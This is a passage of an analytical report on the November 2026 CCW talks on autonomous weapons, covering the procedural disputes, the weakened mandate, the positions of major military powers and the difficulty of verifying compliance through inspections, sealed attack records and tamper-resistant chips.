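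### Russia's objection over observers

The first dispute of the conference, over who could speak, began the week before. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would accept the agendas and rules of procedure only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken these conditions, the whole slot would have to stop.

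The restriction would have applied to campaign groups too, but Russia's complaint was about the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also criticised the conditions, although its position on a treaty was closer to Russia's.

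The dispute disrupted the opening of the Review Conference on 16 November, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had to cancel some formal meetings and did much of the work in private. According to 日本時事新聞, the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also dropped the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is a large part of a Review Conference's purpose.

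Because the CCW's parties settle procedural disputes by consensus, a quarrel about Ukraine used up time they had set aside for autonomous weapons. In many other international bodies, members can settle such disputes by majority vote.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's proposal had clear majority support early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the faster timetable. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then weakened. By Thursday evening the main passages were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand it.

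The talks ran past their Friday deadline, with Russia among the states slowing them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Overnight, treaty supporters made one concession after another. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At around 2 a.m. the proposal was to negotiate an instrument of undecided status that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the proposal contained neither, and the group's task was to "elaborate" an instrument.

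Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and outsiders could not watch the meetings he describes. But a Reuters report, carried by Chronicle.lu as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), also describes hours of overnight argument over a few words.

Supporters of a treaty made almost all the concessions because they preferred a weak mandate to none, whereas Russia gave little sign of minding if the conference failed. The consensus rule gives every party a veto, so the party that minds failure least has the strongest position. Russia's delegation also reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Whether or not this was true, the claim made further argument in the room almost pointless.

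It is harder to tell what the United States and Israel would have accepted. Reuters lists both with Russia as opponents of binding rules, but neither had to block anything itself while Russia was refusing.

### The two-year mandate

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties endorsed the elements in the experts' September report and gave the group until their 2028 meeting to turn them into an instrument, again by consensus. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states can carry them out. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. It must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

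The group will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will report on progress when the parties meet from 10 to 12 November. The group now has to write the instrument itself, which is more than the 2023 mandate asked for. But it has only 20 days for this, fewer than the seven states, Schialer or the United States had proposed.

States will argue about legal form at least twice more, because the group needs consensus to recommend a protocol and the parties need it again to adopt one. If the group fails to agree on a report, the parties will need consensus even to give the group more time.

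Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, was the most positive about the outcome. Its foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a release (reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist reports that Switzerland also defended the compromise by arguing that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

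The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The critics are right that the parties retreated during the week, but Switzerland's defence also has some merit, because Thöni could not overrule Russia.

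Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its own count, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist makes a weaker claim, describing these 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Reuters also put support at around 100 countries, though it may have relied on the same count. If all 98 were parties to the CCW and voted in favour, they would exceed the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of the 128 parties.

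### Whether consensus is worth the delay

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. Rules that bind neither the United States nor Russia would do little to reassure either of them. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's government told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states agreed on them by consensus, and that the countries with the most advanced technology had to take part.

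A text that passes by consensus also has political value, even if it isn't binding. Neither the United States nor Russia blocked the September report, so neither can easily dismiss its definition of an autonomous weapon as something other countries invented. A majority could have written a stronger definition, but the states that opposed it would have been free to ignore it.

However, the veto gives the major powers more protection than they need, since they could decline to join a protocol. A state may still want to block a ban that would bind only others, because the ban would stigmatise its weapons and give its allies a reason to object to them. Such pressure would harm the state's interests, but most of the parties apparently think it would be good.

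Keeping the major powers in the talks has also produced little new law. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has changed from a goal into a condition for any action. This gives "disproportionate leverage" to any state willing to withhold its agreement.

Voting could also weaken the CCW, because states that lost a vote might stop attending, and the CCW would then lose the broad membership that is its main advantage. The parties would probably also need consensus to give up the consensus rule. The majority's best leverage is therefore the threat to negotiate somewhere else. According to Løvold, Belgium hinted at this before the conference when it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. The threat works only if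 the major powers would rather influence a treaty than ignore one negotiated without them.

### The bans on blinding lasers and landmines

The parties to the CCW have agreed on a ban by consensus before. At the First Review Conference, in Vienna in October 1995, they adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It prohibits using these weapons or transferring them to anyone, and the United States, Russia and China have joined it. Sweden and the ICRC had campaigned for a ban for years. People often cite the protocol as a ban on a weapon that armies had not yet used, although a Chinese company was already marketing a portable model.

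The protocol is narrow because its ban depends on what a weapon is designed to do. An army can still use lasers to guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if one accidentally blinds somebody, as long as it takes feasible precautions. The September 2026 definition of an autonomous weapon depends instead on what a system can do, so it also covers weapons that armed forces already rely on, such as the Phalanx.

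The Pentagon had resisted the ban, but in September 1995, a few weeks before the conference, it cleared the way by renouncing lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Under the consensus rule, continued American opposition could have blocked the ban, however many other states supported it.

The parties at the same conference could not agree on landmines, which many armies held in large numbers. After two more sessions, they adopted restrictions in May 1996 that still allowed anti-personnel mines. Supporters of a full ban then made their own treaty outside the CCW.

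The same rule and many of the same delegations produced both results, so procedure alone cannot explain the difference. The major powers gave up little by accepting the laser ban, whereas a ban on mines would have taken away a weapon they used. Autonomous weapons as a whole are more like mines. A narrow ban would have a better chance if it covered a weapon that the major powers did not expect to need. But the ICRC's main proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, may not meet that condition. Drones, mostly controlled by pilots, already kill many of the soldiers who die in Ukraine. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, which gives armies a reason to want drones that can attack soldiers without a pilot.

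## What the United States, Russia, China and other military powers want

None of the three largest military powers supports a treaty like the one the ICRC proposes, but they object for different reasons. The United States has its own detailed rules and wants international ones to be voluntary. Russia argues that existing international law needs no additions. China supports a ban in principle, but only on weapons that almost no military would want.

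### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Many people, including some senior officers, have assumed that it does require this approval. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described such a requirement as well within current policy.

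The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually afterwards.

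The directive is more specific about testing. It requires the Pentagon to test hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or request further input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before an armed service fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

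Guns like the Phalanx are exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects. The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if the senior officials approve, whereas the ICRC would ban them.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must tell Congress. The directive applies only to the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

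### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 rules may have changed. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gives some idea of what to expect. It calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can control. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, which looks like a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

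A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces, and that those countries might then restrict access to their bases. An enemy could also manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident. These risks give an army selfish reasons to want reliable weapons, with or without a treaty.

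Congress may put some of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the senior review and the rule on human judgement legal requirements, and would require records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

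The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The debate in Washington is therefore mostly about how to field autonomous weapons safely rather than whether to have them.

### Why Washington prefers voluntary norms

American officials give a humanitarian reason for not ruling out autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, they argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If they are right, a binding rule could delay weapons that would save lives, but there is still little evidence from actual wars.

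The United States stressed in Geneva that a voluntary text is easy to revise, which is an advantage for a country that now plans to review its own rules every year. A treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the US Senate, which is hard to get for any arms agreement. But rules that are easy to revise can also be loosened easily, and a single presidential memorandum was enough to reopen the directive.

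The memorandum discusses competition more openly. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and it accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but have said that it may be compelled to if its competitors do. A voluntary text would leave the United States free to develop these weapons.

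Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is based on the same reasoning. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew the lesson from Ukraine that armies must adapt quickly. According to an internal memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

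That mission makes autonomous weapons, as defined here, more attractive, because large numbers of drones would otherwise need large numbers of pilots. It does not require them, since a pilot can fly a cheap drone. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive writes in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine showed that AI-enabled weapons are necessary.

### Russia's appeal to existing law

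At the November 2026 conference, Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a working paper it had submitted in 2024. According to Jurist's summary, Russia argued in that paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The two claims support each other. If existing law already protects civilians from these weapons, a new treaty would bring little humanitarian benefit but could still deprive a state of a useful weapon, so on balance the state should reject it. Russia also argued in a 2019 working paper that autonomy can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's stress or fatigue; if so, a ban might even harm civilians.

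The CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 give Russia some support, because they describe the Convention as seeking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. But the law that Russia considers sufficient already strikes such a balance, for example in the rule on proportionality, so weighing defence interests again when deciding whether to clarify that law counts military needs twice.

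The balancing argument also has no obvious limit, because Russia hasn't specified how large a humanitarian benefit would justify giving up a weapon. Under the consensus rule, it can decide for itself that no proposal offers enough. Similarly, Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, a rule that would not require Russia to change anything.

Russia has a clear interest in autonomous weapons. It is fighting a war in which both sides jam each other's drones, and its V2U drone can reportedly choose its own targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If so, Russia would be defending a weapon it already uses.

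### China's five criteria

China's position sounds much closer to that of treaty supporters. In April 2018 it said at the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a July 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. This resembles the two-tier approach, but China defines "unacceptable" so narrowly that very few weapons would be prohibited.

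The 2022 paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China first used them in 2018 to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. The table applies them to a drone that searches a town for an hour and attacks anyone carrying a rifle. Its operator cannot contact it after launch, its software is fixed, and a timer disables it at the end of the hour.

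| China's criterion | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive or other means to kill. | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task. | Probably, though a person chose the town and the hour |
| Nobody can terminate it once it has started. | Arguable, because the timer ends the mission |
| It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets. | No, because it looks for rifles |
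| It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. | No |

The drone could kill police officers, guards and surrendering soldiers and still not count as "unacceptable". An engineer can keep almost any weapon out of that category by giving it a timer, a target profile or fixed software. The Phalanx also falls outside the category because sailors can switch it off, as does the Harpy because it attacks only radars.

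A weapon that did meet all five criteria would be of little use to an army, because it might attack the army's own troops and nobody could stop it. It would also already be illegal, because it would be indiscriminate. China could therefore join a ban on such weapons without giving up any system it is likely to want. Joining would also improve China's diplomatic standing somewhat and hurt that of the United States, which doesn't support a ban.

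More charitably, a government may sincerely fear machines that learn and escape human control, and the 2022 paper requires acceptable weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. Read strictly, that rule would exclude a drone that has lost its radio link. But breaking the rule doesn't automatically make a weapon unacceptable, so a large group of weapons falls into neither category.

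China's weapons programmes give it reasons to keep the ban narrow. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and at a parade in September 2025 its armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. The parade is evidence that China is investing in uncrewed weapons, but only weak evidence that they are autonomous, because a display doesn't show how a drone chooses its targets.

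It is unclear how far China's position has changed. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 it was still among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. In September 2026 it let the experts adopt a definition that does not require a weapon to learn or to kill indiscriminately. That is a real concession on which weapons the talks should cover, but it does not commit China to prohibiting any of them. China also does not appear to have withdrawn the five criteria.

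### India, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine

India has called a binding treaty premature. It wants the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warns that a looser definition could include guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues report that India and Israel both had reservations about "context-appropriate human control and judgment", asking, for instance, whether it would apply during design as well as use. India has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and is building up its own arms industry, so it has reason to avoid rules that would favour countries already ahead.

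Israel opposes binding rules and wants to keep the word "lethal", although it initially supported a clarification that a weapon can be covered even when it kills nobody. Binding rules could harm Israel more than most states, because its Harpy loitering munition has been on the market for decades and it depends on automated defences against rockets and missiles.

South Korea has encouraged discussion of military AI while avoiding commitments. Its foreign ministry funded the UN study *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), which drew on a conference that South Korea and the UN held in Geneva in December 2023. But the country faces a large hostile army across a fortified border and has fewer young men to conscript every year. Its companies have built sentry guns that can detect intruders by themselves, though a person normally decides whether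 to fire.

Turkey accepted the September text as a restatement of existing duties. It is a major exporter of drones. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, meaning everything in the selected area. Such weapons help Ukraine fight a larger army, but it also relies on European governments that want rules, so it has little to gain from loudly opposing those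 rules.

### Europe and the division within the OECD

Several European states that want rules on autonomous weapons also buy them. Germany, Spain and Sweden, for example, have the Patriot air-defence system, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The German company Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine. Helsing says the HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, but that a person remains involved in critical decisions.

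The two-tier approach would let states keep missile defences, so this is less hypocritical than it may look. But governments that own such weapons have an interest in flexible rules. In August 2025 eleven European states, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, submitted a paper in which, according to Bruun and colleagues, they took the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context. That view could allow both a Patriot battery and an HX-2 drone used in an empty field.

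British policy is similarly ambiguous. According to The Cove, an Australian army website, one British defence directive refers to "appropriate human oversight", while broader doctrine promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The broader doctrine adopts the campaigners' standard but lets it vary with the situation, much as American policy does.

The table compares the positions of six states on the main disputes.

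| State | Binding instrument | Definition | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers a voluntary text | Keep "lethal" | "Appropriate" judgement; control is not an existing legal duty |
| Russia | Opposed | Keep "lethal" | Each state should choose its own forms |
| China | Supports a ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Keep "lethal" | People should be able to suspend acceptable weapons |
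| India | Considers it premature | Include "identify" | Reservations about the draft wording |
| Israel | Opposed | Keep "lethal" | Reservations about the draft wording |
| Britain | Willing to negotiate with the legal form left open | Leave out "identify" | "Meaningful", but dependent on context |

Three of these six states, the United States, Israel and Britain, belong to the OECD, and their positions differ in every column of the table. The wider membership is also divided. Bruun and colleagues list 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, though those states did not settle whether the result should be binding. The list includes 22 of the OECD's 38 members. Among the 16 not on it are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, Turkey and Poland. The Netherlands was also missing, perhaps because its ambassador was chairing the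 talks.

The split predates that declaration. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed their own draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing humanitarian law. All seven are OECD members, and none of them joined the 42. Five of the seven states that sought a binding protocol in November 2026 are also OECD members. OECD members also disagree over the word "identify", which Japan supports and New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain oppose.

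OECD members were still more likely than others to be ready to negotiate. About 58% of them (22 of 38) joined the declaration, compared with 22% of the other parties to the CCW (20 of 90). The AI Principles, which call for AI to be safe and accountable, are an unlikely cause, because all 38 members have endorsed them, including the 16 that did not join. A better explanation is that 17 of the 22 that joined are European, and many of those countries have supported humanitarian arms treaties since the 1990s.

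### Testing the explanations

Governments may resist binding rules because they think new law is unnecessary, because they want a military advantage, or because they expect their rivals to cheat. Outsiders cannot observe these motives, but each should lead to somewhat different behaviour.

Part of the American record is consistent with a sincere belief in existing law. The United States adopted its directive in 2012, two years before the Geneva talks began, and the directive's rules on testing are more detailed than anything in humanitarian law. The United States and its allies have also proposed text that restates the law, as a government with this belief should be willing to do. Turkey's acceptance of the September text is also consistent with such a belief.

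The belief explains much less of the fight over legal form. If a rule already binds a state, repeating it in a protocol should add little to that state's burden. A cautious lawyer might worry that courts or critics would read new duties into the repetition, which is a reason to draft carefully. Russia, however, reportedly refused even to let the mandate mention prohibitions and restrictions, although existing law contains many of both. China has argued for a new prohibition, so it cannot think new law is wholly unnecessary.

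Military advantage explains more of these countries' positions. None of the nine countries on Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military systems joined the 42, although one of them, Iran, is not a party to the CCW. Bruun and colleagues attribute the disputes over definitions to states' vested interests in which weapons a future instrument would cover. China's criteria fit this pattern especially well, because they would prohibit only weapons with almost no military value. Pakistan's support for rules also fits, because a country that expects its richer neighbour to win a race in autonomous weapons has good reason to want limits on both countries.

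France and Germany are harder to explain this way, since both have large arms industries and both joined the 42. Their preference for flexible rules suggests that they expect to keep the weapons they want. It is also unclear why a country in the lead would oppose a treaty. The United States has other powerful weapons, so a ban could preserve its lead by stopping poorer rivals from using cheap autonomous weapons to catch up, but only if those rivals obeyed it.

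Distrust explains why American officials say that competitors could compel them to build such weapons, and why they prefer a text they could abandon without breaking the law. It may also explain why Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, were not among the 42. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both joined. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, so fear of Russia does not determine a government's position on autonomous weapons.

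Russia resisted negotiating at all, and the simplest explanation is that it wanted to keep its weapons free of new limits. Distrust doesn't easily explain its conduct, because a state that feared cheating could use negotiations to demand inspections and refuse to join the treaty if it didn't get them. Russia's quarrel with the European Union over Ukraine probably also made it less cooperative in general.

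The United States has the most mixed motives, and what could change its position depends on which motive is strongest. Reliable checks on rivals would make a treaty more attractive if distrust is the main obstacle. But if the United States mainly wants to keep an advantage, better checks could make a treaty less attractive, because it would have to open its own weapons to inspection and give up any that broke the rules.

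## Why compliance would be hard to verify

Governments that distrust each other would want to check that rivals were obeying a treaty, but this would be difficult for autonomous weapons because often only the software makes them autonomous. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) concludes that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, supports a ban and so has no motive to exaggerate the problem.

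### What an inspector would have to establish

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous weapons that attack people, and an inspector visits a base with 100 armed drones. She can count and measure them and photograph their cameras and warheads. But a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can have the same body, sensors and computer as one that doesn't. To verify compliance, she would have to establish that the software cannot attack people without an operator's command, and that nobody will change it after she leaves.

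Reading the software would not settle the second point. According to Altmann, armed forces would consider this far too intrusive, and they could quickly install a different version afterwards. Some weapons would not need a new version. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and autonomous modes to suit the mission. The software may also contain a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to predict even with full access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that methods for explaining such networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

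Missile inspectors could measure physical differences that a software update could not change. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. According to the same paper, inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different warheads.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how chemical weapons inspectors visit declared plants, test samples and compare trade records with each country's annual declarations. Much of the equipment they check has civilian uses, so inspection can work for dual-use technology. But deleted software may leave no trace, unlike a nerve agent, which leaves residues that a laboratory can find.

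### The cost of letting inspectors in

Anyone who studied a drone's software closely enough to detect cheating might also learn which decoys fool it and how to jam it. A simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out this risk, which can prevent an agreement that both sides want.

In an invented example, a state gains 4 by secretly keeping banned weapons if nobody finds out, and loses 6 if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, the average gain from cheating is:

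4 × (1 − p) − 6 × p = 4 − 10p

Cheating is no longer worthwhile when p is greater than 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. Now suppose that inspections expose secrets, which harms the inspected state by 10p, and that the agreement benefits it by 3. The state will accept inspections only if 10p is no more than 3, so p can be at most 30%. Its rival needs p to be more than 40%, so they cannot agree, even if neither intends to cheat.

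| Version of the example | Detection needed | Detection accepted | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Above 40% | Up to 30% | No |
| Inspections expose half as much | Above 40% | Up to 60% | Yes |
| Getting caught costs 16 instead of 6 | Above 20% | Up to 30% | Yes |
| Cheating gains 1 instead of 4 | Above 14% | Up to 30% | Yes |

Satellites and spies can also help, since a state cannot refuse them as it can refuse inspectors. If they caught 20% of violations, inspections that caught just over 25% of the rest would bring the total above 40%, and the inspected state would accept inspections at that level.

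*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops the theory behind this example. In its model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement (the security requirement). The harm from exposure in this model depends on what the rival would do with the information, rather than being fixed.

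They prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each state would notice the other's cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by making one. The monitoring would never need to be perfect, because the agreement also saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

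Iraq shows why compliance can be hard to verify. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They wanted access to the office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide.

The INF Treaty had a better outcome. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They later devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. In the example's terms, this reduced the harm from exposure. No equivalent sensor exists for a drone's software.

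The theory explains why states may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them, but it doesn't show that verification is the obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. Verifiability was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The government then commissioned technical studies, published in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

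### Why drones are an especially hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspecting a common technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

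| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships: agreements that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006: no agreements |

The researchers call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Their data cover 24 technologies over 29 periods, five of which fall in this zone. Only one of the five, for biological weapons, produced an agreement, and that treaty has no verification system. The researchers expect military AI to face the same problem.

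The theory rests on only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which states had little reason to limit. But it may also understate how hard verification would be, because Vaynman and Volpe compare military technology with civilian technology, whereas an inspector of autonomous weapons would have to distinguish two military versions of the same drone.

### Sealed records of human decisions

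An alternative to inspecting weapons beforehand is to check attacks afterwards. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that armies keep a sealed record of each attack by a remotely operated weapon. The record would include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired.

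The army would keep these records, but a device open to inspection would calculate a code called a hash from each one. Changing a single bit of a record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. An international organisation would collect the hashes. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the organisation could request some of the original records and check that they matched their hashes.

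A matching record would be good evidence that a command came before the attack and that the weapon was in contact with the console. The video could also expose an operator who approved every target within two seconds. The organisation would normally hold only hashes, so the scheme would reveal much less than an inspection of the software. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

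Checking a sample could be enough. If 2% of a state's attacks broke the rule and the organisation examined 50 records chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one violation would be:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

This assumes that every attack leaves an accurate record. A state could keep unregistered drones without recorders and use them for its illegal attacks. It could also falsify a record before sealing it, for instance by having software issue the commands while a soldier pretended to give them on camera. A hash proves only that nobody changed the record after it was sealed. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating systematically.

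The scheme would also help verify only some rules. Gubrud and Altmann designed it for a treaty that requires a person to order almost every attack, but the elements that states endorsed in November 2026 would allow some weapons to choose their own targets. If a radar-hunting munition were out of radio contact, a sealed record could show who launched it and what limits they set, but not who approved the target.

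### On-site tests and tamper-resistant chips

An inspector could ask an army to demonstrate that a drone will not attack without approval. A successful test would show only how that version of the software behaved that day. The army could replace the software the next day, or write software that detects a test and behaves differently during it, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests with its diesel cars.

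Inspectors may have a better chance of detecting the army's own tests. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that these trials would be hard to hide. This is plausible for a large swarm, but less so for a small drone that engineers can test partly in simulation.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a chip that could prove what a machine was doing or block forbidden uses. In a drone, it might let a state prove that the drone needed a human decision without revealing much else. But a chip that only reported would be useless once the state stopped cooperating, and when war broke out, an army could replace a chip that blocked attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls preventing such a swap "a very difficult problem". Engineers would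 also have to turn a phrase like "context-appropriate human judgement" into a rule that a chip could check.

Most of the other recent technical work concerns much larger systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate computing power, detect large training runs and check that model test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. Neither kind of monitoring would detect a drone with a small vision model.

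*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes research into limits on the computing power behind military AI. It suggests that computing power may correlate more closely with risk in military systems than in AI generally, but does not test this. The idea seems more promising for large command systems than for cheap drones.

### Limits on visible features

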